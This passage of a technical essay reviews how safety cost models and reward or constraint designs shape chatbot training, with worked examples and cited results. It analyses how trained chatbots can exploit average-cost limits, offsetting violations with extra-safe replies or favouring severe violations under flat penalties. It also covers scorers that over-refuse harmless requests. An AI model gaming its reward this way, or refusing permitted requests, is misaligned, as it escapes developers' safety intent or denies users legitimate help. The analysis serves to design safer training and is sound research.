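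Afsharrad and colleagues prove that with learned thresholds, if the scorer can put every training pair in the correct interval, the loss has no finite minimum, because stretching all the scores and thresholds together keeps reducing it. They add a penalty on large values to prevent this. The learned spacing between thresholds also reflects how annotators use the words, which may not match how much worse one harm is than another.

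### What theory predicts about finer labels

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse when finer labels help. They put feedback on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the first reply is better, 0 means that the second is better, and values in between express weaker preferences. They assume only that labels are right on average, meaning that the mean label for any pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first reply.

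Under this assumption, the standard loss has the same expected value whether the labels have two levels or five. With unlimited data, both kinds of label would train the same scorer. But finer labels are less noisy, so the scorer learns more from a limited dataset. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove this by showing that finer labels reduce Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a model can fit random noise.

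Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two replies. Pass/fail labels are then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. If people can also answer "equal", the labels might be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which gives the same mean but a variance of 0.06. Estimating the mean with the same precision therefore takes almost three times as many pass/fail labels. In experiments, scorers trained on finer labels were also more accurate, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

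The theory suits labels that express agreement or confidence. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the reply. The theory doesn't cover severity. Everyone may agree that E is worse than D and that D is worse than C, so both comparisons get a label of 1 however large the difference in harm. More pass/fail comparisons of the same pairs wouldn't show which difference is larger. That information has to come from severity labels or from pass/fail questions that use several different thresholds.

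### A cost model with a line at zero

Safe RLHF's cost model combines comparisons with pass/fail labels. Annotators first mark each reply as safe or unsafe. They then compare replies to the same prompt for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness. The loss for each pair has three terms:

$$L = -\log\sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log\sigma(s_w C_w) - \log\sigma(s_l C_l).$$

Here $C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful reply and $C_l$ the cost of the less harmful one, while $s$ is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term separates the costs of the two replies. The other two push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Dai and colleagues explain these terms as comparisons with an imaginary reply that lies on the line between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero.

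If D has a cost of 1 and E a cost of 3, the three terms are 0.13 for the comparison, 0.05 for E's label and 0.31 for D's label. Most of the remaining training pressure therefore goes toward raising D's cost farther above the line. For B and C, the labels push both costs below zero and the comparison keeps C's cost above B's. The cost can then show how close a permitted reply is to the line, which the scorer can't learn from pass/fail labels alone.

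The cost model is better at classifying replies as safe or unsafe than at ordering pairs of replies. Over three rounds of training, it classified 85% to 96% of test replies correctly but ordered only 74% to 76% of pairs correctly. A version trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of replies and ordered 70% of pairs correctly.

Its costs also have no fixed unit, so although zero marks the line, a cost of 10 has no set meaning. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, scored several chatbots this way on 2,000 prompts. A chatbot without safety training had an average cost of 10.6 with a standard deviation of 19.7, and one trained with Safe RLHF had an average of −11.6 with a standard deviation of 10.1. They attribute the spread partly to the wide range of values the cost can take. When costs vary this much, the average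 can stay within a limit despite many violations, a problem the next section discusses. In its later rounds, Safe RLHF added a small penalty on the squared cost to restrain extreme values.

### Does comparison push harmless replies over the line?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons and pass/fail labels conflict. When both replies in a pair are harmless, the comparison still forces a gap between their harm scores and raises the score of the slightly worse one. $K$ replies to a prompt produce $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels. With enough replies, the paper argues, the comparisons outweigh the labels and push a harmless reply's score above zero.

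Their example fixes the cost of a very safe reply at −0.9 and lets the cost of a slightly less safe reply vary. Five replies give ten comparisons and five labels, so the comparison counts twice as much as the label. The second reply's cost then settles at about +0.1, on the unsafe side, although the reply is labelled "safe".

The example doesn't match Safe RLHF's loss, which includes the labels of both replies in every pair, so adding comparisons also adds label terms. With equal weights, the second reply settles at −0.45, which is safe. More generally, a harmless reply can't settle above zero as long as the replies it is worse than stay below zero. At a cost of exactly zero, the label pushes the harmless reply down with a gradient of 0.5, while a comparison with any reply below zero pushes it up with less than 0.5. The example also assumes that five replies give ten comparisons of the same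 two, but they give only one, and comparisons with more harmful replies would push the second reply down.

In another example, Pandit and colleagues report a large loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model already orders correctly. But they put the safe reply where Safe RLHF puts the more harmful one. With the replies in the correct positions, the loss is about 0.44.

Comparisons do create gaps between harmless replies, which is the part of the objection that still holds. The gap between B and C is useful because it reflects how close each reply is to the line. But a gap between two equally innocent replies is noise, and a chatbot may learn to avoid one of them for no reason.

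Pandit and colleagues' experiments are stronger than their derivation. They trained a cost model on 2,500 replies with pass/fail labels, using binary cross-entropy, and compared it with Safe RLHF's cost model on replies to 1,000 prompts. The new model classified 786 of the Safe RLHF chatbot's replies as safe, and human experts agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86, so it recognised at most 12% of the safe replies. For example, it scored as unsafe a reply that told a novelist nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith.

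The difference was just as large on XSTest, an external set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with innocent ones containing alarming words. On the Safe RLHF chatbot's replies, the new cost model scored 0.91 out of 1, while Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07. Human experts scored 0.89.

Safe RLHF's cost model failed badly on this material, but these results don't show that training on comparisons was the cause. The new model also started from a different language model, and its training data deliberately included harmless replies with sensitive words. Either difference could explain why it reacts less to keywords. A proper test would use the same replies to train one model with each loss.

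Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can't represent partial risk or severity, and suggest severity scales as future work. Their cost is also a probability between 0 and 1, so it saturates at high logits. If D and E have logits of 5 and 8, the cost model meant to fix Safe RLHF gives them nearly the same cost, about 0.993 and 0.9997.

### Are pass/fail scorers too peaked to serve as rewards?

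Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that safety classifiers such as Llama Guard give probabilities bunched near 0 and 1. They say this gives reinforcement learning too little information to make small trade-offs between safety and helpfulness, so the chatbot refuses too often. They add that judge models that reason at length have the opposite problem, giving scores that are too flat.

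Their scorer reads a written set of rules along with the conversation, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it. It learns from pass/fail labels and from comparisons of an unusual kind, in which the reply stays the same and the rule changes. For the car example, a strict rule might forbid any usable instructions and a lenient one only complete guides. Reply D breaks the strict rule but not the lenient one, so it should look less safe under the strict rule. The loss is a comparison with a margin, like Llama 2's, applied to the scorer's log-odds under the two rules. (The printed formula subtracts them in the wrong order, apparently by mistake.)

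A language model builds the rules by listing types of violation within a category, sorting them by severity and writing versions that forbid only the worst few. These versions don't always work as intended, so Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues keep a pair of rules only if a classifier that flags a reply under the lenient rule almost always flags it under the strict one too. They inspected 100 of the pairs they kept, and 85 had the intended order.

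Saturation supports their complaint about probabilities, but part of their explanation is doubtful. They call peaked scores "effectively non-differentiable", but reinforcement learning doesn't need to differentiate the reward. It only needs different replies to receive different rewards, which logits already provide.

Their own measurements suggest that ranking replies correctly matters more than spreading their scores widely. They tested the scorers on pairs of replies from Safe RLHF's data. Llama Guard's scores for the two replies differed by 1.39 on average, too much to be a gap in probability, yet it identified the safer reply only 59% of the time. The new scorer was right 76% of the time, with an average gap of 1.71. The effect of the severity comparisons is clearest in two reduced versions of the scorer, identical except that only one used the comparisons. Adding them raised accuracy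 from 66% to 77%, while the average gap fell from 1.81 to 1.60.

Better calibration wouldn't solve the problem either. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues present calibration as part of what makes a good reward. On one test set, their scorer's calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.119 for Llama Guard. But D and E are both certain violations, so a perfectly calibrated scorer should give both a probability near 1. In clear cases like these, good calibration produces the peaked scores that Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues object to. A reward that separates D from E has to measure something besides the probability of a violation.

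They also used each scorer to train a chatbot under five sets of rules. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. The figures below are averages over the five sets for REINFORCE++, a form of reinforcement learning and one of the two training methods used.

| Scorer used in the reward | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
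| Llama 3.1, a general language model used as a judge | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

The new scorer beat Llama Guard on both safety and helpfulness under every set of rules. This is the most direct evidence that a classifier can make a poor reward, but it doesn't show that peaked scores are the reason, because Llama Guard also performs poorly on unfamiliar rules. Its F1 score on a benchmark of custom policies was 0.13, against 0.76 for the new scorer. Two of Llama Guard's five results have exactly the same numbers, which may be a copying error. Training a chatbot with the version of the new scorer that lacked severity comparisons would have been a cleaner test.

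The general language model produced the safest chatbots under all five sets of rules, so a developer who cared only about the number of violations would choose it over the configurable reward model. But the reward model, the more finely trained scorer, produced much more helpful chatbots that were still safer than those trained with Llama Guard.

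## Turning the score into a reward or a limit

The developer has to combine the harm score with some measure of helpfulness. One way is to calculate a single reward for each reply from both. Another is to reward helpfulness alone and set a limit on harm across many replies.

### Three reward rules

The five replies about locked cars show how much the choice of rule matters. A gate rewards a permitted reply with its helpfulness $h$ and gives a violation zero. A product rule gives every reply $h(1-g)$, so harm $g$ reduces the reward gradually. A layered reward gives permitted replies $h(1-g)$ and violations $-g$.

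| Reply | $h$ | $g$ | Gate | Product | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B: general advice | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.54** | **0.54** |
| C: just short of the line | 0.8 | 0.45 | **0.8** | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| D: mild violation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.6 |
| E: severe violation | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.95 |

The gate favours C, which is just under the line, because it ignores harm below the threshold. The product favours B, because the extra detail in C raises helpfulness by a third but cuts $1-g$ from 0.9 to 0.55, which lowers the product overall. Unlike the gate, the product therefore gives the chatbot a safety margin.

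That margin depends on the request, because some questions have no useful answer that is far from a violation. If general advice had a helpfulness of only 0.4, B's reward would be 0.36, and C would have the highest reward under the product too.

The product's main fault is that D earns more than A, so a chatbot that can't find a good permitted answer would learn to commit a mild violation rather than refuse. A steeper discount, $h(1-g)^3$, lowers D's reward to 0.06, which is less than the refusal earns. But a reply exactly at the threshold and as helpful as D would still earn 0.11, slightly more than the refusal. A later section examines OpenAI's safe-completion training, which uses a product.

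The layered reward removes this fault for any values of $h$ and $g$ between 0 and 1. Permitted replies get at least 0, and violations get at most −0.5 when the threshold is 0.5. Like the product, the layered reward favors B, but it also ranks D above E. Some driving agents, also covered later, train on a layered reward.

### What each rule needs from the scorer

A pass/fail scorer is enough for a gate, which depends only on whether a reply crosses the threshold. The product needs a score in which equal steps represent equal increases in harm, because it counts a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 the same as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Severity levels alone don't provide that spacing. The layered reward needs an accurate label near the threshold and a useful score on both sides of it.

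A saturated classifier can turn a product into a gate, even though the formula looks graded. Suppose a developer uses the probability of a violation as $g$, and the scorer assigns 0.007 to B and C, 0.993 to D and 0.9997 to E. The product is then 0.60 for B, 0.79 for C and almost zero for D and E, so C is again the best reply.

Random error also changes the results. If the scorer's reading of $g$ varies between scorings with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average rewards are as follows.

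| Reply | Gate | Product | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.95 |

The gate now favours B, because C loses its whole reward whenever the scorer wrongly marks it as a violation. A noisy gate can therefore produce a safety margin by accident. It also has the same fault as the product, since D passes often enough to earn more than a refusal. The layered reward penalises C much more heavily than before, which is useful if the developer wants a wide margin but harmful if users need answers like C.

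Moving the threshold has the largest effect on the gate. At 0.4, C becomes a violation and B gets the gate's highest reward. At 0.65, D becomes permitted and gets the highest reward instead. The product has no threshold, so its rewards stay the same. The layered reward is highest for B in both cases, but at 0.65 it gives D 0.36, again above the reward for refusing. A developer who is unsure where to set the threshold therefore risks less with a graded reward below it.

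None of these rules forbids violations outright, because training maximises the average reward. Under the layered reward, a chatbot that gives only B and D earns more than one that always refuses, as long as D makes up less than about 38% of its replies. A developer who wants to control that percentage directly can set a limit instead.

### Limits on average cost

With a pass/fail cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the violation rate, so a limit of 0.1 allows violations in at most 10% of replies. With a graded cost, the same limit applies to average harm. A chatbot that always gives B has an average harm of 0.1. One that refuses 90% of the time and gives E, the complete guide, the other 10% has an average harm of 0.095. Both satisfy the graded limit, but only the second ever breaks the rule.

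A graded limit still restricts the violation rate if harm scores can't be negative. Every violation in the example has a harm of at least 0.5, so an average of 0.1 allows violations in at most 20% of replies. This bound is loose, and it weakens quickly as the limit rises.

Suppose the developer limits average harm to 0.35, where the threshold for a violation is 0.5, and asks for as much helpfulness as possible. The best choice among the five replies is to give B half the time and D half the time. Average harm is then 0.35 and average helpfulness is 0.75, slightly more than any mixture of B and C can achieve within the limit. Half the replies are violations, so a limit on average harm can permit frequent violations even when it is well below the threshold.

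Training usually enforces a limit by turning it into a price. The reward becomes

$$r_\lambda = r - \lambda c,$$

where $r$ is the reward for helpfulness, $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. The price rises while average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call $\lambda$ a "shadow price for harmfulness". They use it to choose among a fixed model's replies without retraining the model. Under their assumptions, average cost never rises as the price goes up, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the price that just meets the limit.

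For the limit of 0.35, that penalty weight is 0.6. At this weight, B and D have the same net reward, 0.54, while C has 0.53. A violation is the best reply at any weight below 0.6, B is best between 0.6 and 5, and refusal is best above 5.

### Safe replies that pay for violations

The problem is worse when costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, where a cost above zero marks a violation and training limits the average cost. Four replies with costs of −4, −2, +1 and +3 average −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero although half of them are violations. The two safe replies offset the two unsafe ones, and making a safe reply even safer would offset further violations.

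Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy*, call this "safety compensation". They tested it on a chatbot whose average cost was already below zero but whose replies were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make the chatbot safer, because it already met the limit and nothing in the method pushed harm down further.

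Their alternative, rectified policy optimisation, replaces each cost $C$ with its positive part, $\max(C, 0)$. The four costs above become 0, 0, 1 and 3, and their average of 1 now exceeds a limit of zero. The average can now be zero only if no reply is a violation.

In each round of training, the method

1. samples a batch of replies and divides them into safe and unsafe ones according to the sign of their cost;
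2. trains on the safe replies for helpfulness alone;
3. trains on the unsafe replies for helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost, and divides the result by $1+\lambda$ to keep the two groups on a similar scale;
4. raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a fixed maximum.

This $\lambda$ never falls, so violations early in training permanently increase the penalty for later ones. The maximum keeps the penalty from growing too large, but it also means the method can't guarantee a violation rate of zero.

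Peng and colleagues trained two models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, and compared the results with those of Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains directly on comparisons for safety and helpfulness, one after the other. The table gives the change in average helpfulness score, the average cost, and the share of safe replies according to the cost model and to GPT-4. GPT-4 judged replies to a largely different set of prompts.

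| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Rectified | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
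| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Rectified | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Llama trained with Safe RLHF clearly shows compensation. Its average cost was far below zero, but the cost model classified 23% of its replies as unsafe. Rectification cut that share to under 9% without reducing helpfulness.

The Llama comparison is also fairer. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues compared their chatbot with versions that other teams had trained and released, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. The cost model's percentages probably overstate safety for every method that trained against it, and GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of the rectified chatbots' replies unsafe.

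In theory, rectification has the drawback of removing any pressure to lower harm below the threshold. If the cost in the running example is $g - 0.5$, A, B and C all have a penalty of zero, and C becomes the best reply once $\lambda$ is above 1. The safety margin disappears, as it does with a gate. The experiments don't show this happening on average, since the rectified chatbots had lower average costs than the others. The rectified chatbots may have learned a general caution that extended to permitted replies. A developer who wants to be sure of a margin could lower the cost model's zero point so that replies like C also incur a penalty.

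### Three ways to add up violations

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning theory. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, distinguish three standards for a system that learns over many episodes, or complete runs of a task. Each standard compares the expected cost of the policy used in an episode with a budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and four successive policies have expected costs of 2, 8, 4 and 6.

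| Standard | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violations can cancel | −3 + 3 − 1 + 1 | 0 |
| Only positive differences count | 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 | 4 |
| No episode may exceed the budget | Check each policy | Episodes 2 and 4 fail |

The first standard allows a system to alternate between overcautious and unsafe policies and still report a total of zero. Yu and colleagues note that such swings occur in practice. The second standard prevents this cancelling but allows some violations while the system learns. For the algorithms introduced with it, the bound on total violation grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so running four times as many episodes doubles the bound on the total and halves the bound on the average per episode.

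To meet the third standard, an algorithm needs to know one safe policy from the start. It then estimates the cost of other policies pessimistically, adding an allowance for everything it hasn't yet observed, and uses only those that fit the budget even so. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, achieves this with high probability. The price is lost reward. Compared with the best policy within the budget, the total loss is at most on the order of

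$$\frac{H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}}{\bar C - \bar C_b},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $K$ the number of episodes. $\bar C$ is the budget and $\bar C_b$ is the expected cost of the known safe policy. If that policy only just fits the budget, the denominator is small and the algorithm may lose a lot of reward while it learns.

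Even the strictest standard limits only expected cost. A policy with an expected cost of 4 satisfies a budget of 5 in every episode, even if its actual cost is 0 in nine runs out of ten and 40 in the tenth. The algorithm prevents a low-cost policy from offsetting one that exceeds the budget, but it still lets low-cost runs offset high-cost runs of the same policy. It also relies on a small, countable set of states, which a chatbot doesn't have.

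### Limits on probability and on the worst cases

A developer can instead limit the probability of a violation directly. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian*, require an agent to complete an episode without any violation with at least a given probability, and require a given level of confidence that it does so. If $s$ test episodes were free of violations and $v$ were not, the confidence is

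$$1 - F(p;\, s+1,\, v+1),$$

where $p$ is the required probability and $F$ is the cumulative beta distribution. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of episodes are safe, a tester needs 58 episodes with no violations. If one episode contains a violation, the total rises to 92.

This test is pass/fail, but the training signal is graded. Belzner and Wirsing sum the violations in each episode, so an agent that hits one obstacle gets a lower total than an agent that hits ten. They point out that this gives the learner more information than a binary signal would. The sum is zero only when the episode has no violations, so the graded signal and the pass/fail test count the same episodes as safe. During training, the method also gives more weight to reward when the current confidence is high and more to safety when it is low.

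Adding confidence to a limit on average cost is less useful. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a chatbot under a deliberately pessimistic limit and then test it on prompts held back from training. The test computes an upper bound on the average cost,

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average over $m$ replies, $s$ their standard deviation, and $t$ a factor that depends on the required confidence. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no chatbot at all.

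This protects against a lucky sample, but it doesn't stop low-cost replies from compensating for violations. With the four costs from before and 95% confidence, the bound is about 3.2, so the chatbot fails a limit of zero. With 1,000 replies in the same proportions, the tester is surer of the average, so the bound falls to about −0.36 and the chatbot passes, although 500 of the replies are violations. It is also unclear what the limit means, because this cost model learns only from comparisons, without the labels that Safe RLHF uses to place the line for violations at zero.

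A newer method, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), compares whole distributions of costs. It sorts the costs of the new chatbot and of a reference chatbot, then compares them rank by rank, from lowest to highest. The aim is for the new chatbot to have lower costs at every rank, because a chatbot with a good average can still cause rare disasters. Developers can give some ranks more weight than others, for example by counting only those with the highest costs.

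The constraint is weaker than this aim. It requires the improvements to add up to a set amount but doesn't subtract the increases in cost at ranks where the new chatbot is worse. Suppose the reference has costs of −4, −2, +1 and +3, and the new chatbot has −44, −2, +1 and +50. The first rank improves by 40, so the average improvement is 10, which meets the requirement used in the experiments. But the worst cost has risen from 3 to 50, and the average cost has also risen. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if such reversals vanish, which they say typically happens as training proceeds. A constraint that put all the weight on the worst rank would reject the new chatbot in this example.

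Their experiments also suggest that the weighting matters more than the comparison of distributions. With equal weights, the cost model rated 92% of replies safe, about the same as Safe RLHF's 93%. With all the weight on the worst costs, it rated 97% safe, even though the average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. This is good evidence that average cost can be a poor guide to the violation rate. Putting all the weight on the worst costs made replies somewhat less helpful, but a smoother weighting that rises exponentially toward the worst costs reached 96% with helpfulness close to Safe RLHF's.

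Most of the versions that gave more weight to the worst costs also beat Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini compared the replies and judged the exponentially weighted chatbot's less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28% of cases and more harmful in 20%, with the rest tied. It judged the equally weighted chatbot's replies less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 38% of cases and more harmful in 40%.

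### Why a flat penalty can encourage worse violations

A limit on the violation rate has its own weakness. Suppose a chatbot may break the rule in 10% of its replies and otherwise maximises helpfulness. Its best strategy is to give C 90% of the time and E 10%, because D uses as much of the allowance as E and is less helpful. A flat penalty has the same effect. If every violation receives a penalty of $\lambda$, D scores $0.9-\lambda$ and E scores $1-\lambda$, so E is ahead by 0.1 however high the penalty.

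Economists call this a failure of marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement a law gives against committing a larger offence instead of a smaller one. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published 1970) gives the example of a thief who loses a hand for stealing five dollars and "had just as well take $5,000". If a minor assault carries the death penalty, the law does nothing more to discourage murder. Stigler concludes that penalties and the chance of detection should rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that a larger crime never brings a net gain over a smaller one.

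With a graded cost, where the reward is $h - \lambda g$, D scores higher than E once $\lambda$ is above about 0.29. The layered reward also ranks D above E, as does the rectified cost if its penalty is high enough. A pure gate scores D and E equally because it gives both violations zero reward, however helpful they are.

Stigler's point that deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the probability of punishment also applies to scorers. With the noisy scorer described above, D has an 84% chance of a penalty and E practically 100%. A flat penalty above about 0.63 would then favour D over E, because the scorer misses mild violations more often. Stigler also observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, since obeying the law then brings less protection. Similarly, the noisy scorer wrongly punishes C 31% of the time, which narrows the gap between C and D.

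Lowering the penalty for D makes E less attractive by comparison, but it also makes D more attractive compared with C, so marginal deterrence doesn't mean that a developer should simply penalize mild violations lightly. Friedman and Sjostrom (1993), in *Hanged for a Sheep*, examine this interaction for criminal law and ask whether the more serious crime should always carry the heavier punishment. For a chatbot, a developer can usually avoid the conflict by keeping the penalty for D high and making the penalty for E even higher. If the system commits almost no violations, the difference between D and E hardly matters.

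### When a penalty becomes a price

The main objection to graded penalties is that those penalised may come to see a violation as permitted as long as they accept the penalty. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) and the earlier *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provide contrasting evidence about people. Gneezy and Rustichini followed ten Israeli day-care centres for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of them fined parents 10 shekels (then about $2.70) for collecting a child ten or more minutes late. Late pickups at those centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 and stayed high after the fine ended. The four centres without a fine saw no such increase.

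Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and now they had reason to think that a small payment was the worst they faced.

But this fine was flat, so the study is evidence against low fines, not against graded ones. In the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, Deschamps and Pénin studied a fine that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the child could be excluded as a last resort. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff, so grading may not have caused the fall. Still, a graded penalty doesn't always encourage the behaviour it punishes.

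The psychology may not apply to AI training, because a reward formula doesn't replace a feeling of duty toward day-care staff. But the same arithmetic applies. A large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh any finite penalty, and a smooth penalty barely lowers the reward for the smallest violations. Under the product rule, a reply with a harm of 0.51 gets nearly the same reward as an equally helpful one with a harm of 0.49.

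Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, which draws on a 1984 article by the legal scholar Robert Cooter, explains that a sanction, unlike a price, creates a sudden jump in cost where forbidden behaviour begins. The jump helps keep people from crossing into forbidden behaviour even when the exact size of the penalty is uncertain.

A developer can get both the jump and the grading from the layered reward, which falls sharply at the threshold and keeps falling as violations get worse. For a reply with a helpfulness of 0.9, it drops from about 0.45 just below the threshold to −0.5 at the threshold, and then to −0.95 for a reply as harmful as E. The jump still has to be larger than anything the chatbot could gain by crossing the threshold, including on requests where every permitted reply is nearly useless. If helpfulness ran from 0 to 10 and the penalty stayed between 0 and 1, a chatbot could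 raise its expected reward by risking a violation for a modest chance of a very helpful permitted reply.

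## What the optimiser does with each signal

Two rewards that rank replies in the same order can still train a chatbot differently, because group-normalised training uses the normalised reward $A_i$, called the advantage, rather than the raw reward. A reply's advantage depends on the other replies in its group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a tiny difference in reward affect training as much as a large one.

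### Groups without a signal

With a pass/fail reward, every advantage is zero if all the replies in a group pass or all of them fail. For a prompt on which the chatbot breaks the rule with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ replies with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Violation rate on the prompt | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 53% |
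| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | 0% |

At a violation rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, and the model learns nothing from them under a pass/fail reward. Dynamic sampling discards such groups and draws new ones, but it would need to draw about 13 groups to find one with a violation. A graded reward can still rank the replies in these groups, for example B above C.

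When a group does contain a violation, the push against it is strong. A single violation among eight replies has an advantage of −2.65, while the other seven have +0.38 each. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, work out what this does across prompts. With very large groups, normalised pass/fail training maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$, where $q = 1-p$ is the pass rate, instead of $q$ itself. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives the same function up to a constant. Its slope is

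$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which is about 10 at a violation rate of 1% and 2 at a rate of 50%. Cutting the rate from 1% to zero raises this objective ten times as much as cutting it from 51% to 50%, whereas the plain pass rate would count the two improvements equally.

The weight of 10 doesn't mean that the model changes faster on prompts with rare violations. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if $k$ of $G$ replies pass, the update has a direction, from the failing replies toward the passing ones, multiplied by

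$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

This multiplier is the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one violation in eight, and zero for no violations. In their simplest model, which has one adjustable number per prompt, the average update with groups of eight is about 18 times smaller at a violation rate of 1% than at 50%. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be about 25 times smaller. With very large groups, the division would reduce the difference to a factor of five, but most groups of eight contain none of the rare violations that the division is supposed to emphasise.

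Larger groups are a remedy, but generating the extra replies takes a lot of compute. According to Bay and Yearick, getting 95% of the large-group update takes 11 replies when half of them fail, but 69 when 5% fail. Their approximate formula gives about 250 at 1%, and it underestimates the number for rare outcomes.

Developers also can't fix this by raising the penalty on dangerous topics. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 10 on prompts about weapons and 1 elsewhere. The factor of 10 multiplies both the standard deviation and each reward's difference from the mean, so it cancels, and the single violation among eight replies still has an advantage of −2.65. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies this cancellation for any multiplier shared by all replies to a prompt, and applies the multiplier after normalisation instead.

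### How much the missing signal costs

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured the problem in mathematics. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one logged run with groups of four answers, 69% of groups had no signal, because every answer was wrong (55% of all groups) or every answer was right (14%).

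If the model had a 25% chance of solving each problem, only 32% of groups would have lacked a signal. The actual figure was higher because the model nearly always solved some problems and almost never solved others, and both kinds produce uniform groups. Chatbots probably show the same pattern, since a few kinds of prompt can account for most of their violations. An average violation rate is therefore a poor guide to how many groups will provide a signal.

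Their fix gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, whatever the rest of the group contains. With this change, accuracy on new problems averaged 73.8% over seven runs, compared with 28.4% for normalised training and 25.5% for the untrained model. But most of this gain was specific to small groups. With groups of eight, normalised training reached 81.7% and the fix reached 85.8%. On harder problems, also with groups of eight, the fix did slightly worse than normalised training, at 29.3% against 32.3%.

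These results concern mathematics, where the model starts out mostly wrong. A chatbot that passes 99% of the time would get +1 for nearly every reply. The updates from those rewards cancel on average, so the fix would mainly add noise when violations are rare. The fix looks more useful for prompts on which the chatbot nearly always breaks the rule.

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on harmful requests with pass/fail safety rewards. In half the groups of eight replies, all eight were unsafe. When every reply in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no safety signal. This does little harm if the replies are all safe, but if they are all unsafe, the model gets no direction where it has the most to learn. The objective also included a bonus for varied output, which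 still applied when there was no safety signal. Over training, unsafe replies to difficult prompts stayed common and became more diverse.

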